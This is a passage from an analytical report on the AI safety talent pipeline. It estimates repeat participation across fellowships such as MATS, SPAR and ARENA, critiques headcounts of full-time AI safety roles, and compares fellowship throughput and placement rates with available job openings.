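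Only 6% of the MATS profiles show a direct link with SPAR and 3% show one with ARENA, while 85% list no earlier fellowship. These shares are small given that Kairos and Constellation describe a "well-worn trajectory" from ARENA to SPAR to MATS. The compiler concluded that late-stage fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence. That conclusion depends on people listing their junior programs on LinkedIn, and many do not.

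### How far to trust the dataset

The nine rows add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the published total. The compiler does not explain the difference, but perhaps 18 people attended two of the nine fellowships and appear in both rows. The compiler must have listed some people under only one of their programs, because the links include 43 between pairs of the nine, which should put more than 18 people in two rows. IAPS also has nine links with GovAI but only four alumni with another fellowship.

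The discrepancy has little effect on the percentages. Adding up the rows gives 91 of 665 people with an earlier fellowship, or 13.7%, compared with the published 12.4%.

Omissions from LinkedIn matter more. The compiler warned that fellows are much less likely to post about less competitive programs. Arb Research found something similar in its survey of AI Safety Camp participants, where six of 20 had not listed the camp on later applications. People who answer a survey about a camp probably value it more than those who don't, so the real share could be higher than 30%.

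Fellows' biographies provide a rough check on the ERA row. In ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, at least five of the 30 fellows (17%) mention an earlier program such as SPAR, ARENA or a GovAI fellowship. The figure in the dataset is 9.5%. With only 30 people, the difference could be due to chance, and some fellows may have left programs out of their biographies.

The compiler estimated that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. The compiler found 218 MATS fellows, about half of the 446 that MATS announced around the start of 2026. A commenter thought the gap was more likely due to people who left AI safety no longer mentioning MATS than to senior people removing it to avoid unwanted messages. If so, the missing alumni may have done fewer programs than those in the dataset, which would make the dataset's rate of repeat attendance too high.

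Timing has the opposite effect. Someone who finished a fellowship in 2025 had little time to start a second one, so the 11.1% who did one afterward will rise as recent fellows continue their careers. The 12.4% who did one before is also too low, because it averages over every cohort and the earliest fellows had few programs to attend first. A person who joined MATS in 2022 could have done AI Safety Camp, but not ERA's current program or a 300-person round of SPAR. The share for 2026 alone is probably higher than 12.4%.

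### People who return to the same program

Kidd, commenting on the dataset, said that on average about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. He presumably worked from MATS's own records rather than from what people put on LinkedIn.

MATS's published totals roughly agree with him. The first eight cohorts had about 486 to 489 places, or 40 to 43 more than the 446 fellows MATS announced. If returning fellows account for the whole difference, they filled 8% or 9% of the places after the pilot. The later totals of 527 and 631 alumni give a similar share, if the summer 2026 cohort reached its planned size. Rounded cohort sizes and early departures could explain part of the difference.

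MATS has not always defined its total the same way. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS claimed to have "accelerated 450+ researchers" in three and a half years. In its next call, it reported 446 fellows over four years. "Researchers" may include people who were not fellows, so subtracting the earlier total from the later one could give a negative number of new alumni.

Participants can also be counted twice because MATS gives each extension phase its own cohort number. The winter 2023–24 program is 5.0, for example, and its extension is 5.1. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, so counting every numbered cohort as a new intake would turn the 98 fellows of summer 2025 into about 170. MATS avoids this in the analysis of its 2025 alumni survey by assigning each person to their latest cohort. Of the 106 people it could classify, 54 fall under an extension.

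Training phases at the start of a program can also cause double counting. In winter 2023–24, according to MATS, one mentor accepted 30 people into a month of remote training and took ten of them into the research phase. Adding the totals for both phases would count those ten twice and include 20 people who never became MATS fellows.

### From seats to first-time fellows

The dataset can be used to correct Kairos and Constellation's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 for repeat participants. If *S* is the number of seats and *r* is the share of seats taken by people who had already done a fellowship, the number of first-time fellows is *S* × (1 − *r*). With *r* at 12.4%, this gives about 1,750 to 2,190.

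To count each person once, in the year they started, the right rate to subtract is 12.4%, the share of participants with an earlier fellowship. The 21.5% figure also includes people whose other fellowship came later, so subtracting it would remove their first seat as well as their second.

The number of different people active in 2026 is lower than the number of seats but higher than the number of first-time fellows, because it includes people who, like Maya, started in an earlier year.

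The 12.4% figure is probably too low, so 1,750 to 2,190 is best read as an upper bound. The table shows the effect of correcting for some of the omissions.

| Assumption | Seats taken by repeat fellows | First-time fellows in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's published rate | 12.4% | 1,750–2,190 |
| Profiles omit 30% of people's earlier fellowships | 17.7% | 1,650–2,060 |
| Published rate, plus 10% returning to the same program | 22.4% | 1,550–1,940 |
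| Both corrections | 27.7% | 1,450–1,810 |

The 30% comes from Arb's survey of a single camp, and applying it to LinkedIn is a guess. The 10% has better support, because AI Safety Camp's 39 repeat attendees in 402 places is almost the same rate as Kidd's figure for MATS. The last two rows assume that the dataset left out people who returned to the same program and that nobody belongs to both groups. They show how sensitive the answer is and are not a substitute for the first row as a measurement.

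The true number of first-time fellows could be higher than estimated for two reasons. First, the dataset has no row for SPAR, which supplies between a quarter and two-fifths of the seats. SPAR mentees are often at an earlier stage than MATS fellows, so fewer of them may have done a fellowship before. But even if none of 800 SPAR mentees had, the correction would be too large by only about 100 people. Second, the compiler counted ARENA as another fellowship, although it is a bootcamp that isn't included in the 2,000 to 2,500 total, so a few of the people removed were first-time research fellows.

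The missing alumni could matter more. If none of them had done an earlier fellowship, the true rate would be 4% to 6%, and the number of first-time fellows could be as high as 2,400. That is very unlikely, because returning MATS fellows alone fill about 10% of the program's places, so the upper bound is reasonable but not strict.

### Overlap between courses and fellowships

The dataset covers nine fellowships and no courses, so it cannot show how many fellows had first been through BlueDot Impact or a university reading group. With courses included, the overlap is probably much larger than 12.4%, because some fellowships built a course into their program. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, scholars began the fellowship with a remote training phase in which they completed Alignment 201, an advanced course from the AI Safety Fundamentals series, with a discussion group.

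MATS dropped Alignment 201 the next winter. It still described the ideal candidate as having knowledge equivalent to completing the introductory AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, but it encouraged people who did not meet the criteria to apply.

Bootcamps draw on some of the same people as other programs. ARENA reports that eight of the 26 participants who finished its eighth round, in May and June 2026, came from "AI safety work or fellowships". That category includes independent researchers and people with jobs in the field as well as people who had just completed another program, so the share coming straight from another program could be anything up to 31%.

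Surveys have not shown how many people attended more than one program. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys from 2020 and 2023 that asked people working on or likely to work on global catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. The answers measure influence, not attendance, because a person who took a course and found it unimportant would not mention it. The funder also found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and the answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents and covered jobs, funding and publications, but its published results do not include the other programs people had attended.

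If, hypothetically, half of the 1,750 to 2,190 first-time fellows had already taken a course, only about 875 to 1,095 would be new to organized programs. The other half would equal about a tenth of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni, all starting a fellowship in a single year. That seems high for BlueDot alone, but some would come from the many university groups that use its curricula. The overlap would reduce a combined count of course and fellowship participants by a smaller proportion, because courses account for so many of its seats.

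### Ways to remove the duplicates

#### A question on every form

The easiest remedy is for every program to ask participants which of these programs they have already completed, and in what year. Each person has only one first program, so the number of people equals the number of participants who answer "none". Maya, the hypothetical engineer with four seats, would answer "none" only once, when she started her BlueDot course. Organizers could publish the totals without exchanging any names.

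Applicants would have little extra work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant reports spending about 22 hours on MATS's process and finding that most fellowships ask similar questions, so much of the work was pasting in polished answers.

MATS's summer 2026 application form asked about applicants' earlier involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programs. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a fault swapped two panels of the form. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw the panel for courses, and those who ticked "structured course" saw the one for research programs, so the program names are reliable only for people who ticked both. With a working form, MATS would have had the program histories of more than 2,200 applicants.

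The application question that lists kinds of involvement may be dropped, because organizers choose questions to select people, not to count them. The number of kinds an applicant ticked barely predicted whether mentors ranked them, scoring 0.525 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. The analysis recommended replacing the list with a question about what applicants had built, published or contributed. That might improve selection, but it would remove the easiest way to measure overlap.

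According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, MATS asked applicants in summer 2026 whether they had applied before, and 567 of about 2,200 had. They made up 26% of applicants and 46% of those whom at least one mentor ranked. The form accepted only "yes" or "no", so MATS cannot tell which cohort they had applied to before or whether they had got in. MATS had presumably rejected most of them, so the 26% measures repeat applications, not repeat attendance.

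A standard question would intrude slightly on applicants' privacy, because they would have to tell a program that might reject them about everything they had attended. Some might hide earlier fellowships for fear of seeming to collect them. Organizers could reduce both problems by asking only people who have accepted a place.

#### Matched alumni lists

Organizers could instead compare their participant lists and count the names that appear on more than one. This would cover past years as well as future ones and would not depend on participants' memory or honesty.

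Names and email addresses are unreliable for matching because people change their names, spell them differently and use several addresses. Even within its own five most recent application rounds, MATS found 54 duplicate records, including 24 in one round. It linked each person's records under a single code and removed the names before analyzing the data. Two organizers would need to do the same across lists collected in different formats.

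Matching participant records across programs is a greater privacy risk than asking participants directly, because each organizer could learn where else its alumni had been. Organizers can limit this risk by using a shared secret key to turn each email address into a scrambled code, then comparing only the codes. But the field is small, and anyone with the key and a list of likely addresses could generate the codes and identify people.

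Removing names protects people even less if the records include biographies or application essays. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues showed that language models can identify people from pseudonymous profiles with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. They also designed an attack that matches people across two text databases that contain no names. Organizers who want to count overlaps safely should therefore exchange codes and dates without the text.

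#### A shared identifier

A shared identifier would give each person one code to use with every program, as ORCID does for academic authors. Organizers could then trace each person's path through several programs, such as a course in 2024 followed by a bootcamp in 2025, rather than only counting the overlap between two lists. Kairos's pilot database, Talent Commons, could serve this purpose if enough organizations joined.

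A shared database of participants would be the most accurate remedy for counting new participants, but also the most intrusive. It would hold each person's history across the field, including every rejection if it covered applications. Employers and funders might want to see that history, and a leak would expose everyone in the database. Letting people opt out would protect them but make the count less accurate, since those who leave may differ from those who stay. For example, people rejected by several programs have an obvious reason to opt out.

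Outsiders who compile public profiles face a milder version of the same problem. The people in the LinkedIn dataset had published their own profiles but had not agreed to appear in a table of fellowship careers. The compiler releases the raw data only in response to individual requests, and asks people outside major AI safety organizations to explain why they want it.

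## Counts of full-time AI safety roles

The number of full-time jobs in AI safety is about as uncertain as the number of people starting entry programs. The most widely used figures come from two forum posts by Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he counted about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as governance. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), he counted about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

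### McAleese's method

McAleese listed organizations and recorded when each was founded, when it closed if it had, and how many FTEs it employed. For the 2025 estimate, he found organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites, and Ryan Kidd of MATS gave him some data. He estimated each organization's staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, then making what he called an "intuitive guess". His technical list has 604 FTEs at active organizations and another 25 at three that closed in 2024. His non-technical list has 500 FTEs.

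He then added up the staff of every organization that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025. For technical work he fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which gives growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% in organizations. For non-technical work he fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time and the 30% can only be an average.

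McAleese had no staff numbers for past years, so he used each organization's current number for every year since its founding. This gave about 50 technical FTEs for 2015. A LessWrong commenter who was around the field that year thought the figure was too high and guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed.

In his published table, the organizations that existed in 2015 were Google DeepMind (30 FTEs), MIRI (10), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10) and the company GoodAI (5), which with one academic makes 56 FTEs. The model counts 30 safety staff at DeepMind from 2010, the year it was founded.

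### Why the fitted curve is too flat

McAleese's 2025 table gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022, but in 2022 he had counted 277. The 2022 figure is too high because the table is based on the assumption that organizations never grow, so the total rises only when someone founds a new one. As a result, the table shows growth of only about 16% a year from 2022 to 2025.

The two published estimates, made three years apart, imply faster growth. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, a compound annual growth rate of 26%, and the total rose from 400 to 1,100, a rate of 40%. The unrounded technical counts, 277 and 604, give 30%.

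McAleese suggested that a more realistic model would start each organization with one FTE and add staff steadily. Applied to his table, that model gives only about 160 technical FTEs in 2022 and growth of 56% a year since then. It probably errs in the other direction, undercounting staff in 2022 and overstating growth, because some organizations, he noted, hire quickly and then level off.

McAleese's 2022 post used a similar assumption of steady hiring and found growth of 28% a year. The lower rate in his 2025 post is not evidence that hiring slowed, because he had also changed how he estimated past numbers.

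#### New organizations or a longer list?

Comparing the two estimates directly avoids the problem of past staff numbers, but the estimates use different lists of organizations. The table splits each estimate by whether an organization was on the earlier list.

| | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Other, 2022 | Other, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 195 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Existed by 2022, but only on the 2025 list | – | 143 | – | 128 |
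| Started after 2022 | – | 238 | – | 195 |
| Only on the 2022 list | 2 | – | – | – |
| People outside the listed organizations | 80 | Not counted | 10 | Not counted |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

The non-technical column adds up to 489 because McAleese's published table has 45 organizations, while the 500 in his text covers 49.

Technical organizations on both the 2022 and 2025 lists added only 28 FTEs in three years, 26 of them at Apart Research. Most of the measured growth comes from organizations that are new to the list, including some that McAleese could have counted in 2022 but did not. Technical staff at organizations grew by 21% a year if those omitted organizations had already reached their 2025 size in 2022, and by 45% a year if they had almost no staff then. The 26% annual rate calculated from the rounded totals falls within this range.

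The same calculation for non-technical work gives growth of 34% to 86% a year, partly because the definition of AI safety broadened. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and distinguished it from work on short-term problems such as bias. His 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each. Both already existed in 2022 and mostly study AI's present effects on society.

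### Objections to the 2025 count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations, which left out the many academics who work on safety elsewhere. The researcher also said that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups and that the center had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed. McAleese agreed that he had used staff at safety organizations as a proxy for the field, and said he might add an "other" category.

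McAleese's 2022 estimate included a group for people who did not work at a listed organization. After a commenter objected that he was counting some Alignment Forum authors twice, he looked up everyone who had posted on that research forum in the previous six months and found about 80 such people, including independent researchers, graduate students and participants in programs such as MATS. The 2022 estimate therefore counted some fellows as workers, but the 2025 estimate has no equivalent group.

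The figures for AI companies also look low. McAleese listed 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter was surprised by the Anthropic and DeepMind figures, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating the numbers at fast-growing companies and that his approach missed staff who work on safety some of the time.

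Some of McAleese's other numbers are probably too high. For broad institutions, he guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. He estimated 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant, which would be about six FTEs. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated such shares.

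Another commenter noticed that the 2025 post had raised the figures for earlier years, including the 2016 total, which went from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than his current count, which would put the technical total between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese attributed the revisions to his longer list and to the change in his staffing assumption.

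Only the longer list supports the commenter's argument. The organizations he missed in 2022 had 143 technical FTEs by 2025, about half his original count of 277, but they may have hired many of those people after 2022.

### Training programs as employers

The first version of the 2025 technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. When a reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers, McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake and removed it. The corrected table lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, and the active technical total fell from 620 to 604. The total row under the table still shows the old sum of 645.

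Apart is also one of several organizations that train newcomers and count as employers. The technical list includes MATS (20 FTEs), Constellation (18), the London Initiative for Safe AI and related programs (10) and PIBBSS (5). With Apart, they have 83 FTEs, or 14% of the technical total. When one of these organizations hires staff to run a larger program, the numbers of fellows and jobs both rise, so the two series are not fully independent.

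McAleese's tables also cover training organizations inconsistently, and both omit BlueDot Impact and Kairos. BlueDot Impact has a team of 20. Kairos grew from three people to 12 during 2026 and aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year. Their combined staff would add only about 3% to the 2025 total, but if an updated list included them, part of its apparent growth would come from the change in coverage.

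### Other counts

#### Estimates for 2022

In December 2022 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, raised its estimate of the number of people working directly on existential risk from AI from 300 to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It excluded people who were still building skills for such work. It combined three estimates by taking their geometric mean:

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
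|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organizations | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted to cover relevant academic work | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 lists, slightly recategorized | 267 | 81 |

This estimate of 400 matches McAleese's partly because his lists are one of its three inputs. The other two inputs alone would give about 460, which broadly supports his total. The three inputs differ much more on technical researchers, where the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest.

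80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Including them would bring the 2022 total to about 1,200, more than McAleese counted in 2025.

Other estimates that McAleese collected for 2022 ranged from about 100 to 300. He calculated his own interval for that year, 140 to 761, by adding up the lowest plausible figures for each organization, then the highest. The interval is probably too wide, because the true total would reach either end only if he had erred in the same direction for every organization. He gave no interval in 2025.

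#### Staff at AI companies

Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at leading AI companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs. According to the summary, Olson's count is not based on a clear definition of safety work.

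Hiring in the six months between the two estimates could hardly explain an eightfold difference at OpenAI. McAleese would not have counted people who filter harmful content or enforce usage policies as safety staff, but it is unclear whether Olson did.

#### "A few thousand"

Several organizations now use a larger but vaguer figure. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes McAleese's 1,100 as a possible undercount because it covers only organizations that call their work AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking AI. It also compares the newer numbers with the 2022 estimate of 300 instead of the revised 400, which makes the growth look larger.

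The wording varies by source. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* refers to a few thousand people focused on the most important challenges from AI. BlueDot Impact refers to people "working to make AI go well" but doesn't define the phrase. Kairos and Constellation wrote of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles. None of them published a list of organizations or a calculation.

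Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader he was confident that the number of people working on misalignment was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organizations in the field. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predictions, but had not published them.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the increase from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025 as 3,000%, or about 54% a year. The 2017 count comes from Todd and the 2025 count from McAleese, whose own model has 110 technical FTEs in 2017. The growth rate therefore combines a narrow early count with a broad later one.

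#### A check against alumni

80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's more than 7,000 alumni have full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's count of 1,100 such roles worldwide were right, BlueDot alumni would hold about 90% of them, which is implausible because the field employed hundreds of people before BlueDot existed. Either that count is much too low, or the alumni figure uses a broader definition of an AI safety role.

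Kairos used a stricter definition and found about 80 alumni of its programs in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for alumni who had taken such jobs, and staff then checked each one and kept only those at organizations they considered mission-aligned. An alumni count therefore depends on which employers qualify, as does a count of the whole field.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

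The other sources can be used to widen McAleese's definition one group at a time:

| Change to the 2025 count | FTEs added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use Olson's figure for AI companies | About 270 | 373 instead of McAleese's 105 |
| Include independent researchers, students and fellows | 80–160 | The 2022 group of 80, at the same size or doubled |
| Include academic work more broadly | About 710 | In 2022 the estimate covering academia was 2.2 times the one from McAleese's lists |
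| Total added to 1,100 | 1,060–1,140 | |

These changes would roughly double the total to about 2,200, at the low end of "a few thousand". Differences in definition alone could therefore explain most or all of the gap.

The calculation is rough. The wider academic estimate may already include some of the students and independent researchers, so they could be counted twice. The academic ratio is from 2022 and may have changed. The table also leaves out support staff. If 80,000 Hours was right that they outnumbered direct workers two to one, adding those missing from McAleese's list would take the total well past 2,200.

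Including fellows in job counts would also count them twice, as trainees and as workers, in any comparison with training programs. McAleese's 2025 list mostly avoids this, so it is more useful for comparing jobs with fellows than for measuring everyone who contributes to the field.

McAleese has not published a count for 2026, and the May 2026 review of the field's hiring needs listed a reliable one as missing information. Extending his fitted rates by a year gives about 1,380 FTEs in September 2026, while extending the 40% growth between his two estimates gives about 1,540. Both figures assume that employers kept hiring at the same pace, and exclude the academics and company staff missing from his lists.

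## Program throughput compared with full-time roles

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in September 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that "deployed research talent" grows 25% a year, and McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year. At those rates, employers add 275 to 440 roles a year. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to have 2,000 to 2,500 seats in 2026. That is roughly five to nine seats for every new role.

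The two sides of this ratio cover slightly different work. McAleese's 1,100 roles include about 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, while the seat count excludes the 300 fellows that Kairos and Constellation expected in non-research programs. Adding those fellows raises the ratio to between five and ten, though most other corrections lower it.

### Corrections to the ratio

Someone who takes several fellowships still needs only one first job in the field. Excluding the estimated 12.4% of seats taken by repeat fellows leaves 1,750 to 2,190 first-time fellows.

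Many of those fellows are part-time. SPAR probably has 600 to 800 of the 2026 seats and AI Safety Camp about 175, and their participants often have a job or a degree to return to. Excluding both programs and removing repeat fellows from the rest leaves 900 to 1,510 people. Excluding the two programs entirely removes too many people, because some part-time fellows look for AI safety jobs soon afterward.

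Other participants already work in the field. BlueDot Impact examined the applications of the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course and estimated that 18 of them (5%) were working on AI safety at the time. If the same share of full-time fellows already work in the field, 850 to 1,440 fellows a year are looking for a first job in AI safety.

Growth in the number of roles understates hiring because employers also replace people who leave. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 275 while 110 leave, employers hire 385. Nobody has published a leaving rate for AI safety, so the 10% used here is an assumption. A broader definition of the field would also roughly double McAleese's total.

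The table applies these corrections one after another.

| Correction | Fellows | Roles or openings a year | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000–2,500 seats | 275–440 | 4.5–9.1 |
| Count each person once | 1,750–2,190 | 275–440 | 4.0–8.0 |
| Leave out SPAR and AI Safety Camp | 900–1,510 | 275–440 | 2.0–5.5 |
| Leave out people already in the field | 850–1,440 | 275–440 | 1.9–5.2 |
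| Add replacements for the 10% who leave | 850–1,440 | 385–550 | 1.5–3.7 |
| Double the headcount to 2,200 | 850–1,440 | 770–1,100 | 0.8–1.9 |

The last row makes the job market look easier than it is. Fellows also compete with experienced researchers, doctoral graduates and alumni of earlier years, and many openings require experience that few fellows have. With 1,440 fellows and 770 openings, at least 670 fellows would still be looking for a job when the next year's cohorts finished, adding to the competition.

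### Published placement rates

A placement rate is the share of a program's alumni later found working in AI safety. Organizers calculate it in very different ways. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn dataset, also estimated a placement rate for the dataset's nine fellowships.

| Program | Share in the field | Whom the figure covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
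| MATS, 2024 survey | 78%, including 29% independent | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | Alumni described their own work |
| MATS, 2025 survey | About 95% at an AI safety organization | 106 of 123 respondents | Opt-in survey |
| MATS, summer 2026 call | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Not published |
| MATS, winter 2027 call | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Not published |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% | 647 LinkedIn profiles | AI tools and personal judgment |
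| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 37%, up from 5% at entry | All 342 people with offers | Online profiles and a survey |
| Anthropic | Over 35% hired by Anthropic | Fellows from past cohorts | Not published |
| Kairos programs | Under 8% at core organizations | About 80 of more than 1,000 participants | AI search, then staff checks |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% become researchers | Participants in the early camps | Outside evaluation by Arb Research |

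#### MATS

MATS has published the most detail about its 2024 survey. Of the 72 alumni who responded, 49% were "working/interning" on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 49% includes interns, and the independent researchers may have been living on grants or savings. Of all respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, which suggests that at most about 25 of the 72 took a job after such an application.

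More than half of the alumni did not reply to the survey, so the true share working in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of them did, to about 90%, if all of them did. People with good news are more likely to answer a survey, so the reported 78% is probably too high.

The 2025 survey is weaker evidence. MATS warns that it relied on volunteers and that engaged, successful alumni were more likely to answer. The 123 respondents were about 28% of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by then. Across all cohorts, MATS's table puts an average of 95% of respondents at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. The written conclusions give a lower range of 50% to "80%+" for AI safety organizations. Of the 106 people in the table, 33 came from the summer 2025 cohort or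 its extension, which MATS was running around the time of the survey, so MATS may have counted some of its current fellows as working at an AI safety organization.

The brief employment claims in MATS's recruitment notices also need a date and a description of which alumni they cover. In one version of its summer 2026 call, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In another, it limited that figure to people who had graduated before 2025. In its winter 2027 call, it gave 75% for all alumni from before 2026. If the older group stayed at 80%, only about two-thirds of the 2025 fellows were in the field. That would be unsurprising, since some had gone back to a degree or had little time to find a job. But MATS has not published separate rates, and some older alumni may have left the field instead.

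#### Other programs

Clay's 80% is a rough estimate. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and described the method as "eyeballing it a bit". Clay found it encouraging that the result matched MATS's own rate, but MATS alumni make up about a third of the dataset, so the two figures are not independent. The dataset may also be missing people who left the field. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in the dataset, about 30, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

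Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and that many others, not counted in this rate, went to work on safety elsewhere. It had earlier reported 40% for its first cohort. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week and a Shot at an AI Career* (2026), the program initially had room for 10 to 15 people, so 40% would be four to six hires. The newer rate covers many more fellows and is more informative, although Anthropic does not give the exact number of hires.

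BlueDot's 2022 figure is unusually complete because its staff looked up everyone with an offer instead of relying only on survey replies. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later. The rate could be slightly too low, since anyone whose work left no trace online and who did not answer the survey would count as outside the field. The course also attracted many people who were already planning such a career.

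Part-time programs have much lower rates. Kairos used a strict definition, and many of its participants were students who had finished recently, so its rate would be higher with a broader definition and more time. Even so, its rate is close to Arb Research's estimate for AI Safety Camp, another part-time program whose early participants had years to find work.

### Testing the figures against each other

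If 80% of 2026's fellows stayed in AI safety, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter the field in one year, more than McAleese's 2025 headcount for the entire field. Counting each person only once reduces the number to between 1,400 and 1,750, which is still too many.

The same contradiction appears in the figures for past alumni, without any forecast. Clay estimated that the dataset covers a third to a half of all alumni of the nine fellowships, which implies 1,290 to 1,940 alumni. If 80% of them worked in AI safety, they would hold 1,040 to 1,550 roles. The low end is nearly all of McAleese's 1,100 roles and the high end exceeds them, which would leave few or none for the many people who entered the field in other ways.

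The headcount is part of the problem. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought McAleese had left out dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work. McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the commenter listed and would add them. Anthropic alone may now employ more former fellows than the 40 technical safety staff McAleese listed at the company. If 115 of its more than 200 fellows had finished, a 35% hiring rate would mean 40 hires. Many of these hires came after September 2025, so they show both how much the count missed and how quickly it goes out of date.

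A larger headcount alone cannot resolve the contradiction. If the field had 2,200 people, grew by 40% in a year and replaced 10% of its staff, it would hire 1,100 people, at least 300 fewer than an 80% placement rate would require.

Lower placement outside the selective programs explains more of the gap. Suppose that 10% of first-time fellows at SPAR and AI Safety Camp enter the field, in line with the rates for Kairos and the camp, and 80% of those at other programs do. About 800 to 1,280 fellows would then enter each year, far more than the 385 to 550 openings implied by McAleese's estimate of the field's size. A field of 2,200 would have 770 to 1,100 openings, but fellows would have to take nearly all of them.

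The remaining difference probably comes from what organizers count as work in AI safety. If only employment and internships count, the rate in MATS's 2024 survey falls from 78% to 49%. Applying 49% to the 900 to 1,510 full-time fellows gives 440 to 740 entrants. A field of 2,200 could absorb that many, and a field of 1,100 might almost be able to. A fellowship can also look like a job on a LinkedIn profile. In Clay's dataset, 11.1% of people went on to another fellowship, and Clay did not publish a rule for classifying them.

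The figures are therefore consistent if the field is roughly twice as large as McAleese's count, part-time programs place about a tenth of their participants, and around half of full-time fellows get a job or internship. All three conditions have some support, but the last applies a 2024 result from one selective program, MATS, to every other full-time fellowship. If those programs place a smaller share of their fellows, the field could be smaller.

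### What participants would have done otherwise

A high placement rate does not show that a program caused people to enter the field. Programs choose applicants with the skills and motivation to succeed, many of whom would have found AI safety jobs anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People willing to do full-time research unpaid are likely to look for another way into the field if a program rejects them.

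BlueDot's follow-up found that the number of people working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123. Of the additional 105, BlueDot classified 85 as already wanting an AI safety career when they applied. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By its own estimate, the course brought in at most 20 people (6% of those admitted), although the share working in the field rose by about 31 percentage points. BlueDot also thinks it helped the 85 who already wanted such a career find good roles sooner, but its evidence for this is their survey responses.

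MATS's evidence has the same weakness. Of the 2024 respondents, 78% said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the effect look stronger, and former fellows can only guess what would have happened if MATS had rejected them. Others reported drawbacks. One respondent would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and another thought that taking part had slowed their involvement in AI safety.

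If an employer hires a former fellow instead of an equally good applicant, the program has changed who works in the field but not how many people do. Anthropic's hiring rate may therefore overstate the program's effect on the field's size, because the company might have filled the same posts through ordinary recruitment. Only employers could say whether they had a comparable second choice.

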